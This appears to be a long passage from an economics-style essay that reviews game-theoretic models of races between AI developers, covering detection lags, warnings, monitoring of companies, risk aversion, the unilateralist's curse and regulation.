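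Real publication would fall well short of this. Any delay gives the company a head start, research kept private restores the reason to race, and foreign rivals can read published findings too. Gan also assumes that progress depends on the developers' average research share, so pooling the work of three companies doesn't speed it up. If companies could build on each other's results and avoid repeating experiments, openness might speed up capability progress as well as weaken the wish to be first.

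### Where the inputs come from

The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of companies all come from one paragraph by the AI Futures Project. Its members, who had spent most of a week on the proposals, wrote that they were "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty" and offered the numbers "for the sake of example".

Gan's estimate of the productivity of safety research comes from the same paragraph, which suggests that regulation based on risk assessments could reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to around 40 per cent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period and works out how fast safety knowledge must grow to produce it. But the AI Futures Project expected such regulation to provide more time and also to encourage companies to use safer designs, monitor their models more closely and withdraw those that misbehave.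 If these measures accounted for part of the improvement, a month of delay would reduce the risk by less than the model assumes.

The estimate also assumes that 50 per cent of computing power goes to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its computing budget into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. The 2025 estimate for Anthropic is about 60 per cent. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27 per cent of its computing costs in the first half of 2026, but the other 73 per cent or more includes free users and internal use as well as research. These figures suggest that the assumed 50 per cent is within the plausible range, possibly towards the low end.

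The exact racing share makes little difference to the main comparison. If Gan fits the contest to a share of 25 per cent instead of 50, racing developers face a 66 per cent chance of catastrophe. With a share of 75 per cent, the chance is 79 per cent. In either case, removing the contest first closes 90 to 92 per cent of the gap.

### Where the calibration fails

The assumed level of danger matters much more. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent, a common rule reduces it to 3.8 per cent, so competition adds 21 percentage points instead of 69. Removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of that gap, while removing it second closes 20 per cent. The contest's average share is 44 per cent, so disregard for rivals is the larger cause.

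If the risk of catastrophe is below about 11.8 per cent, the model can't reproduce a research share of 50 per cent, because impatience and disregard for rivals push developers past that share even without a prize for speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, and a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25 per cent. The risk in the model should be higher than these estimates, because the model assumes that a full-speed takeoff happens. Nobody knows how much higher, so the true figure may still be too low for the calibration to work.

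The calibration also fails if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over less time, so each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous, and slowing down adds more exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals use a 50 per cent research share would do better either to slow almost to a stop or to race at top speed. This is a serious limitation, because the forecasts that Gan cites have medians between 9 and 18 months. If κ instead stays at 0.075, developers race at top speed when the takeoff takes 9 or 12 months, and removing the contest first still closes about nine tenths of the gap.

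The model also cannot be fitted if waiting does too little to reduce the danger. This happens if a year's pause would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 per cent, or if more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having systems in use. If κ is unchanged and safety research is a quarter less productive, developers race at top speed and the chance of catastrophe is 89 per cent. At half the baseline productivity, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all developers choose the same research share. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

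## What developers know about each other

In Gan's model, developers that published every finding immediately would have no reason to race. Real companies reveal far less, and partial disclosure can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending largely on whether a developer learns how advanced a rival is, whether the rival is racing or holding back, or what the rival has discovered about the dangers of its systems.

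### How advanced the others are

Armstrong and colleagues solved their race under three assumptions about what teams know: nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everyone's. As before, a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and µ is the highest possible capability. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
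|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. With an enmity of 1, it sets its safety at half its capability, up to the maximum safety of 1. The stronger team wins, so a disaster can happen only if both teams are fairly weak. Doubling µ, the highest capability a team can have, from 2 to 4 makes a disaster a quarter as likely.

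Teams that know both capabilities choose their safety levels based on the gap between them. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader, ahead by 0.2, sets its safety at 0.4. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing to a leader with a safety level of 0.4 is worth half of 0.4, or 0.2, so the follower doesn't try. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would overtake it. The closer the rivals are, the less careful the leader can be without being overtaken. Close races remain fairly common even when µ is large, so doubling µ from 2 to 4 only about halves the risk.

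Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when teams are hostile and capability matters a lot. When enmity and µ are both low, public information can be safer, because a modest lead is enough to decide the race and let the leader take precautions. The last row of the table shows such a case.

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition, but it is hard to arrange. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to it, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Companies that can compare their models on the same tests are further from complete ignorance.

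In this race the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Their model has two states developing a dangerous technology, and the chance that state i beats state j is

e^(mkᵢ) / (e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ)),

where k is capability minus safety and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 73 per cent of the time if m is 5 and 98 per cent of the time if m is 20. Armstrong's race is the limit in which m is infinite.

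More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. Decisiveness (m) also determines whether openness reduces risk. In an example with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is riskier than private information if m is above about 6, and safer if m is lower. When m is lower, luck matters more, so rivals that know they are equally capable gain less from cutting corners and quickly become more careful. Rivals that know they are far apart in capability compete less whether m is high or low. But a weak state that can't see its rival's capability keeps taking risks.

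(Secrecy doesn't gain much even at the extreme in this example. Armstrong's formulas for an infinitely decisive race put both risks at about 49 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if neither side knew even its own capability.)

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, and low when developers must search through many ideas to find one that works. By that account, companies that enlarge a known kind of AI model are in a more decisive race than companies that need a new discovery. But nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, so their model doesn't settle whether frontier developers should publish their capabilities.

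The Cold War offers examples of both effects. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The United States could not check, believed it was far behind and built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival only slightly ahead, and it set off the space race. These cases fit the claim that secrecy is dangerous when rivals believe the gap is large and openness is dangerous when it is small. But Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate their model, so they are weak evidence for it.

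### Progress behind closed doors

A developer might know exactly how good its rival's released models are and still not know whether the rival is racing. In the pacing model, two firms advance no faster than safety research because each expects that if it cheats, the other will race. That threat works best if cheating is visible at once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm keeps a new capability inside the company for a fixed time L before deploying it. Until then, the capability earns no profit, creates no danger and is invisible to the rival. L is therefore the detection lag, the time between a developer changing course and its rivals finding out.

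In the earlier example, a firm gains 2 from its own progress and loses 1 from its rival's, the discount rate is 3, and the safety speed is 1/2. A firm that cheats by racing gains half a unit of capability on its rival for each unit of time before the rival notices. The rival then races at the same speed and never catches up, so if it took time L to notice, the cheater keeps a lead of L/2.

Suppose that the hazard above the safety threshold is 0.8. While the rival is still pacing, the cheater's profits grow at 2 − 0.5, or 1.5. Subtracting this from the discount rate and adding the hazard gives 2.3. Once both firms race, profits grow at only 2 − 1, and the same sum gives 2.8. The cheater's payoff per unit of its initial profit, counted from when its extra progress reaches the market, is

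(1 − e^(−2.3L))/2.3 + e^(−2.3L)/2.8.

This is a weighted average of two payoffs from the earlier comparison: 0.435 for racing while the rival paces and 0.357 when both race. A longer lag moves the average towards 0.435. Honest pacing yields 0.4, so a developer does better by cheating when the average exceeds 0.4. This happens when e^(−2.3L) is below 0.448, which means the lag L is longer than about 0.35.

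The same calculation for other hazards gives:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None: firms race even if they see everything |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or above | Any lag |

At a hazard of 1.0 or more, a firm does best to keep to the safe pace even if its rival races, so it doesn't need to watch the rival. Transparency matters only at hazards between those two extremes. Even there, it makes the safe pace possible but doesn't ensure it, because racing together remains an equilibrium at every lag.

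On the earlier scale of 30 years to a unit of time, the lag limit of 0.35 is over ten years. The limit is this long because the example's rates are low, with racing adding less than two percentage points a year to profit growth. If every rate were ten times as high, the limit would be about one year.

The assumption that undeployed systems earn nothing and harm nobody is also doubtful. A company can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, which would let a cheater build a lead larger than L/2. If the danger comes partly from training, as in Gan's model, a hidden race endangers everyone before anyone discovers it.

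Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator could work inside each company and track its unreleased models. Their example is METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

### Waiting for the other to stop

Faster detection has a more complicated effect in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart. When the firms observe each other instantly, both stop by a certain ceiling because each can see the other's response. Fudenberg and Koh then add a random delay between one firm stopping and its rival finding out. During the delay, the rival keeps advancing, takes some of the stopped firm's profit and prolongs the danger.

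In their main example, both firms are already past the ceiling, so each would stop if it knew that the other had. The discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 1, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of racing if the unit of time is a year. Progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 0.5 and lowers its rival's at 0.25. Measured in years of current profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop, 1.18 if both race until disaster, and 0.74 if it stops and its rival never does.

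Suppose first that each firm is sure the other is willing to stop. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. With faster news, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop last. Economists call this kind of waiting contest a war of attrition. When news is fast enough, a firm gains little by outlasting its rival, and every extra month of joint racing leaves it worse off, so the firms overshoot the ceiling by only about the average delay.

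The contest becomes much more dangerous if a rival might never stop, whatever it sees. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the probability that each firm initially gives to its rival's being willing to stop. If news takes two years on average, their formulas divide trust into three levels:

- Below about 9 per cent, every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster.
- From about 9 to 17 per cent, willing firms can stop together immediately, but racing forever is also an equilibrium.
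- Above about 17 per cent, stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise race until it heard the news. Two willing firms may still race forever, but the probability falls quickly as trust rises. At 50 per cent trust, it is at most about 4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing in this example. If the hazard were smaller, racing would be less harmful, and firms would need more trust in each other to stop.

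Faster news can also make a fragile agreement collapse. Suppose that each firm gives the other about an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop. The payoffs depend as follows on the average delay:

| A firm's plan | Three years | One year | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on an agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Continue until the rival's stop is confirmed | 1.46 | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| Stop first, without an agreement | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
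| Race forever against a racing rival | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With a three-year delay, waiting for confirmation that the other firm has stopped is so dangerous that each willing firm prefers to stop on the agreed date and hope the other does too. With a one-year delay, waiting is the better plan, but if both firms wait, there is no stop to confirm. Stopping first without an agreement yields only 1.07, less than the 1.18 from racing, so both race until disaster. With a six-month delay, stopping first yields 1.20, and a willing firm no longer prefers to race forever. Disaster is certain when the average delay is between about 6.7 months and 2.3 years, while a stop is possible with shorter or longer delays.

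Even then, the improvement is modest at such low trust. With a six-month delay, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that two willing firms have at most about a 90 per cent chance of racing forever. At 50 per cent trust, the limit is below 1 per cent.

In this example, faster news does harm only if trust is between about 7 and 12 per cent. When firms have more trust than that, faster news never turns a possible stop into certain disaster. Firms with less than about 5 per cent trust race however fast the news is.

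The newsletter Import AI (2026) concludes that slowing or pausing AI will require companies to share information transparently. *Racing to Ruin* supports this conclusion when the information arrives quickly and the firms have some trust in each other. It gives less support to a scheme that only shortens a long delay in sharing information.

The two models differ because firms use news about their rivals for different purposes. A pacing firm uses it to catch a rival that cheats, and can respond by racing again. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm uses it to find out whether its rival has stopped first, and a firm that stops alone can't reverse the decision. A reversible slowdown would therefore need less trust than a permanent shutdown, provided that companies soon learn if a rival keeps racing.

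### Warnings that rivals don't believe

Trust also matters when one developer finds evidence of danger. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) considers two competing labs, each with a private system for detecting serious risks. Each lab decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

If one lab acts on a warning and the other does not, the first may fall behind. Both labs therefore demand such strong evidence before acting that even a compelling warning does not lead them to act together. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, borrowing a term for systems that stay in their old state after conditions have changed.

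Sharing the evidence could help, but a lab that wants its rival to slow down has a reason to exaggerate. It can mislead without lying, by disclosing only its most alarming results. Suppose that a dangerous model gives an alarming result in half of all tests and a safe model in a tenth of them. The rival initially sees a 10 per cent chance of danger. One alarming result from a randomly chosen test should raise its estimate to 36 per cent. But if the rival knows that the lab ran ten independent tests and would show only the worst, the same result should raise it to just 15 per cent, because even a safe model will probably produce one alarming result in ten. (The numbers are illustrative.)

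Selective disclosure can thus weaken an honest warning. According to the model, a warning is most credible when the rival can soon verify it, because a lab has little to gain from an exaggeration that its rival will soon discover. But such a rival is probably also close in capability, which is when a decisive race is most dangerous.

Even developers that believe a warning may respond by moving faster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* points out that a limited disaster could speed up a race if each developer thought its own system safer than its rival's. Suppose a developer gives its own system a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's a 20 per cent chance. If it would lose 100 in a disaster, deploying first instead of letting the rival do so reduces its expected loss by 10. If an accident convinces it that it would lose 1,000, the reduction rises to 100,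 which gives it a stronger reason to hurry.

### Warnings that advertise progress

Rivals may also learn that a developer is ahead when it issues a safety warning. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) cites Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, which alerted defenders but also showed competitors that such a model existed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding acknowledges that public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. Anthropic also published test scores, so competitors didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

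In Ding's model, a lab has proof of a danger and decides whether to publish it. Publication helps defenders reduce the chance of an accident that would hurt both the lab and its rival. The rival accepts the proof, which makes speeding up look riskier. But advanced labs find dangers more often, so publication also suggests to the rival that the lab has made an advance. If the rival could still match that advance, it gains more by speeding up.

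In a numerical example, 70 per cent of labs with proof of danger are advanced, and a rival speeds up only if it thinks there is at least a 60 per cent chance that the lab publishing proof is advanced. If every lab with proof had to publish it, the rival would always speed up. When publication is voluntary, advanced labs stay silent more often than other labs because they lose three times as much when the rival speeds up. The share of advanced labs among those that publish therefore falls to 60 per cent, which leaves the rival indifferent between speeding up and not. In equilibrium, it speeds up 61 per cent of the time when a lab publishes proof.

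Ding then lets labs report to defenders through a confidential channel that the rival can't see:

| | Public warnings only | Confidential channel added |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report their proof | 18% | 31% |
| Other labs that report their proof | 28% | 33% |
| Public warnings that make the rival speed up | 61% | 8% |
| Change in the chance of an accident, in percentage points | −0.02 | −0.16 |

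An advanced lab gains 0.25 more from a public warning than from a confidential one, because the public warning reaches more defenders. It loses 3 if the rival speeds up. If the rival sped up after more than 8.3 per cent of public warnings, the expected loss would exceed 0.25 and every advanced lab would warn confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less advanced labs, and the rival would have no reason to speed up in response. This result depends on the confidential channel never leaking.

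Rewarding labs for publishing warnings can raise the risk of an accident. Without a reward, a lab warns only if the protection it gains outweighs the drawbacks of reporting and of the rival's response. Since the lab itself suffers in an accident, its voluntary warnings reduce the risk on balance. A moderate reward can help further by prompting warnings that labs would otherwise withhold. In the example, however, a large enough reward leads so many advanced labs to publish that the rival speeds up after every warning, and the chance of an accident rises by 0.08 percentage points.

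In the early-warning model, the rival suspects that a lab has overstated the danger, while in Ding's model it believes the lab completely and speeds up because of what the warning reveals about progress. Independent verification would solve only the first problem.

### What monitoring would have to reveal

A monitoring scheme for a slowdown would have to show every developer whether the others are keeping to the agreed limit. It would have to cover unreleased AI models, since a check at release may come too late to stop a cheater from building a lasting lead. Reports would also have to arrive before that lead was worth more to the cheater than continued cooperation. This deadline depends on the danger and on the profit from racing, so the theoretical models don't give a single figure for it.

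The monitor could measure each company's capability privately and report only whether it had exceeded the limit, without disclosing how its models work. That would avoid telling closely matched rivals exactly how close they are, though released models already reveal much of this. If a company exceeded the limit, its rivals would need to know quickly enough to respond.

For a complete stop, the monitor would also have to confirm that each company had stopped. The monitor could make companies less tempted to wait for others to stop first by checking them all on the same date and letting the rest resume if one continued.

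Evidence of danger should be handled differently. The monitor would need all the test results, including the reassuring ones, to rule out selective disclosure. Defenders would need enough technical detail to fix the problem. Rivals would need to know the monitor's conclusion if they are to slow down too, but should learn as little as possible about the capability behind it. Ding recommends that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential logs of mandatory evaluations, which it could compare with the warnings companies choose to publish. Mandatory publication would be a poor substitute because, in Ding's example, it makes the rival certain to speed up.

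Agreements are probably easier to reach before anyone knows who will lead. Bova and colleagues compare windfall-sharing promises made before developers learn each other's capabilities with those made afterward. They find that firms that promise early rarely want to withdraw once they learn where they stand. A company that already has a secret lead has more to lose from inspection, which is another reason to begin monitoring early.

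Monitoring can show what a company has done, but not whether it would stop if its rivals did. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms start with a given amount of trust, and below a certain level they race even if they learn immediately what their rivals are doing. Companies that don't trust each other much would need other evidence that their rivals are willing to stop. One example is agreeing to inspectors before a slowdown begins, since a company that planned to race would have more reason to refuse them.

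## Differences in risk preference and in beliefs about danger

An inspector who found one developer racing and another holding back would know what each was doing but not why. The first might be willing to accept more risk than the second, or it might think the risk is smaller.

In the two-developer example at the start, early release earned a developer 25 and added 5 percentage points to the chance of losing 300. Three developers might respond to that choice as follows. The first accepts the 5-point estimate and decides by expected value, so it expects a loss of 15 and releases. The second accepts the same estimate but would give up 30 to avoid the gamble, so it waits. The third decides by expected value but thinks release adds 10 points, so it expects a loss of 30 and also waits.

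The second and third developers look the same from outside, but if a trusted test showed that the true figure was 5 points, the third would release and the second wouldn't. Public statements don't reliably reveal this difference, because a company willing to take large risks can always describe that willingness as confidence in its safety work.

### How much danger growth could justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated what chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simpler model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10 per cent a year for as long as society uses it, and each year of use brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Jones made these rates up for illustration.

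He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything is therefore equivalent to losing about 6 per cent of consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gained from growth, so the risk is worth taking at first. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

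How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which Jones measures with a number, γ. Each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the one before when γ is 1, half as much when γ is 2, and a quarter as much when γ is 3.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of AI growth | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

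Beliefs about the danger matter just as much. If the danger is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, it costs about 12 per cent of consumption from the outset, and society shouldn't start at any of these levels of risk aversion. Different combinations of risk aversion and beliefs can lead to the same decision. By Jones's formulas, someone with a γ of 1 who puts the danger at 1.55 per cent a year would stop after 4.5 years, and so would someone with a γ of 2 who puts it at 1 per cent.

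In a second model, society takes a single gamble. AI either causes extinction at once or permanently raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Jones also considers the extreme case in which it makes consumption infinite, and the possibility that it halves death rates, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The largest chance of extinction worth accepting is then:

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, longer lives |
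|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people whose risk aversion (γ) is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little danger, because they gain less and less from additional wealth. Longer lives don't lose value in this way and offset the risk of death directly, so they raise the acceptable risk about sixfold when γ is 2 and growth is 10 per cent. An executive who expects AI to cure most diseases might therefore accept far more danger than an equally risk-averse colleague who expects only wealth, even if they agree on how dangerous AI is.

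The decision-maker in Jones's model acts for all of humanity, has no rivals, and can't make AI safer by waiting. The model also implies that rich people should accept less risk than poor people, since they have less to gain from further consumption. This suggests that the wealthy heads of AI companies should be unusually cautious, but the model leaves out profit taken from rivals and the wish to be first.

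### Why a cautious competitor may try harder

A developer in a race risks losing as well as causing a catastrophe, and fear of losing can make it hurry. Economists study this fear in contests, where participants spend money or effort to improve their chances of winning a prize. Risk aversion has opposing effects on how much they spend. It discourages spending because the spending is itself a gamble, but encourages it because spending more reduces the chance of losing.

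Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, found that the more risk-averse contestant always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, which caps a loser's losses. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of their total spending, and the loser goes bankrupt and is left with nothing, however much it spent. If both firms care only about their average payoff, each spends 33. If one of them is risk-averse and values money by its square root, it spends 47 while its rival spends 36, and it wins 56 per cent of the time. The risk-averse firm spends more because spending reduces its payoff only if it wins, and a somewhat smaller prize is still much better than nothing.

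Without limited liability, Skaperdas and Gan found that risk aversion has no single effect on contestants' effort. If the contestants share the prize according to their effort, risk aversion makes no difference, because the payoff is no longer uncertain. Ireland (2004) found that total spending falls as contestants become more risk-averse, but that the more risk-averse members of a mixed group may still spend more than the others. Schmidt, Shupp and Walker also describe the effect as indeterminate across many kinds of contest.

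These contests have winners and losers but no catastrophe that harms them all. A risk-averse developer that mainly fears bankruptcy may race harder than a bold one, while a developer that mainly fears a catastrophe may hold back. Replacing bold executives with cautious ones therefore might not slow a race.

### One mistaken judgement is enough

Suppose developers care only about the common good and have the same attitude to risk, but judge the danger separately. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed that such a group will still act too often if any one member can act alone, a problem they named the unilateralist's curse.

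If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one releases it. With ten developers, the chance would be 65 per cent. The most optimistic developer's judgement determines whether the system is released, just as the most optimistic bidder wins an auction and often pays too much.

In Bostrom and colleagues' general model, each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, each agent has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking the action worthwhile, and the chance that at least one of five acts is 58 per cent, even if none of them is selfish or biased. Competition makes the problem worse. If acting also brought each agent a private profit worth half a standard deviation, the chance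 would rise to 84 per cent.

One developer's mistakes can also change the behaviour of another that judges the danger correctly. In the stag hunt described at the start, A waited only if it was more than about 83 per cent sure that B would wait. If B has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging the danger and releasing, A does better by releasing too.

The unilateralist's curse is most serious for open-weight models because nobody can recall them after release, whereas a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers. Bostrom and colleagues expect the curse to be milder when an action is reversible, though some harm may occur before anyone notices the mistake.

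One remedy is to share evidence before deciding, although developers may withhold warnings or distrust those of their rivals. Another is for each agent to demand a larger margin of safety when others could also act. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone agent should act whenever it estimates the action's value to be above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four, at least one standard deviation. The second remedy works without communication, but a developer that raises its own standard gains little if its rivals keep theirs low.

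### Shared errors, majorities and vetoes

A group can also decide together, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference the following February could agree on safety guidelines. A vote works less well when the voters make the same mistakes.

If all five developers relied on the same flawed test, they would all be wrong together. The chance of a dangerous release would fall from 41 to 10 per cent, but a vote would no longer help. An intermediate case is a 50 per cent chance that they share a single judgement and a 50 per cent chance that they judge independently. If each developer also has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, the rules compare as follows:

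| Rule for release | Dangerous system released: independent errors | Dangerous system released: partly shared errors | Safe system held back: independent errors | Safe system held back: partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any developer may release | 41% | 25% | 0.001% | 5% |
| Majority must approve | 0.9% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| All must approve | 0.001% | 5% | 41% | 25% |

Giving every developer a veto creates the opposite problem from free release, because the most pessimistic developer decides for everyone. If dangerous and safe systems are equally common, a veto is better than a majority vote only when releasing a dangerous system is more than about 47 times as bad as holding back a safe one. If only one system in ten is dangerous, the threshold is about 420 times. Someone who fears extinction may still prefer a veto, but someone who fears a serious but limited accident probably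 would not.

Frontier developers could easily make the same mistakes because they train similar models, use similar tests and hire from the same group of researchers. They may also share a bias towards optimism. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. For AI, that would exclude researchers who refused to join a frontier company. Others exposed to the danger would have no vote either. Adding outside voters could correct a shared bias if their errors were at least partly independent of the developers' errors.

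Whether independent action does more harm than good overall is disputed. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access presumably thought this was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes more easily than failures, and that past societies were often too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have moved them closer to the right amount of independent action. A good historical record would also be weak evidence about actions that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, since a single failure could outweigh many successes.

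### A developer that thinks it is the safer one

In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he concluded that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. In Bostrom and colleagues' account, Rotblat saw the weapon's danger from the beginning and changed his mind because of what he believed about a rival.

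A developer that thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's may reason similarly, and an accident can then make it hurry, as the previous section described. In the basic model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the harm from a catastrophe cancels out, so making the developers more risk-averse would not by itself restore caution.

If a developer thinks itself safer, the cost no longer cancels, but it now favours haste. When the winner takes the whole prize, the developer's advantage from deploying first is

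πₛV − I + D(πₛ − πᵣ),

where πₛ is the probability it gives to its own system being safe and πᵣ the probability it gives to its rival's. As before, V is the value of a safe system, I the cost of deployment and D each developer's loss in a catastrophe. The paper calls the last term the "saviour premium".

In the earlier example, deployment cost 10 and the system was 90 per cent likely to be safe, so a developer wanted to go first if V was above 11.1. If the developer thinks its rival's system is only 85 per cent likely to be safe, the threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe. At a loss of 100, the developer goes first if V is above 5.6. At a loss above 200, it would go first even if the technology were worth nothing to it. A more risk-averse developer with the same beliefs should be more eager to go first, because it gives the catastrophe more weight.

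A developer may be right that the public is safer if it deploys before a rival, provided the rival is certain to deploy and really is more dangerous. But two developers can each believe they are the safer one, in which case at least one of them is wrong. Rushing can also remove the safety advantage that justified it. If a developer is 5 percentage points safer than its rival but loses those 5 points by rushing, deploying first does not make the public any safer.

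The paper describes this as a form of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. Bostrom and colleagues assume that an action has the same value whoever takes it, while the saviour premium exists only because the developer thinks it matters who acts. A higher standard of evidence before release would reduce mistakes caused by the unilateralist's curse. Developers would need a credible comparison of their safety, or good reason to think the rival would also wait, to correct mistakes caused by the saviour premium.

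The paper's examples of this reasoning are the public justifications that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have given for building advanced AI themselves. Such statements are weak evidence of what a company believes, because a company that only wanted to win would also have good reason to make them.

### Why taxing harm may not be enough

A standard economic remedy for an externality is to tax it, so that whoever causes the harm pays for it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show how such a tax can fail when a developer is more optimistic than the regulator and the regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

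A regulator could charge a developer a tax equal to the harm its release actually causes. If the two agree about the risk, this tax leads the developer to choose what is best for society. But suppose a release would earn 10, and the regulator thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of doing 200 of harm to others. The regulator expects 20 of harm and wants the developer to hold back. A developer that puts the chance at 2 per cent expects to pay only 4 in tax, so it releases. Multiplying the tax by five would correct this developer's choice. However, a developer that already shared the regulator's view would then expect a bill of 100 for the same release, and the higher tax would lead it to shelve other, useful systems.

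The regulator could instead charge the developer before release for the harm the regulator expects. A charge of 20 would stop this release whatever the developer believed. But Guerreiro and colleagues' model has two periods, and in the first, the developer can release its system to a limited group of users to learn about the risks. An optimistic developer expects good results and a profitable full launch, so it will pay for a larger trial than the regulator thinks worthwhile. If the developer would also suffer from the harm, its beliefs affect how it weighs that harm too.

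The tax could correct for these differences only if the regulator knew each developer's beliefs. Asking developers wouldn't reveal them, because pessimists would pay a lower corrected tax, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be a pessimist.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator control release decisions directly. The regulator would first either permit full release or require a trial of a certain size. After seeing the trial results, it would either permit wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The developer's private beliefs would no longer determine what happens.

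In the model, this rule achieves the best outcome for society, judged by the regulator's beliefs. An overly pessimistic regulator would still hold back useful systems, and an overly optimistic one would approve dangerous ones. The rule also depends on trials that yield information before serious harm occurs, and it works best when the regulator can reverse a release. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out the market share a developer could gain by releasing while a rival is still testing.

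### Limits for firms with unknown motives

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that trial results become public. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), a firm instead learns about the danger privately as it develops a technology, and the regulator doesn't know what the firm might learn. For any given belief about the danger, the firm wants to go further than the regulator does. This may be because the firm is less risk-averse, ignores some of the harm to others, or receives an unusually large share of the benefits.

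In one example, a technology does either good or harm in proportion to how far a firm develops it. Under the example's formulas, a firm that is 90 per cent sure the technology is beneficial will develop it twice as far as a regulator who shares that belief but is twice as risk-averse would want. The regulator would choose the firm's level only if it were about 98.8 per cent sure. An observer who saw only how far the firm developed the technology therefore couldn't tell whether the firm was tolerant of risk or very confident that the technology was beneficial.

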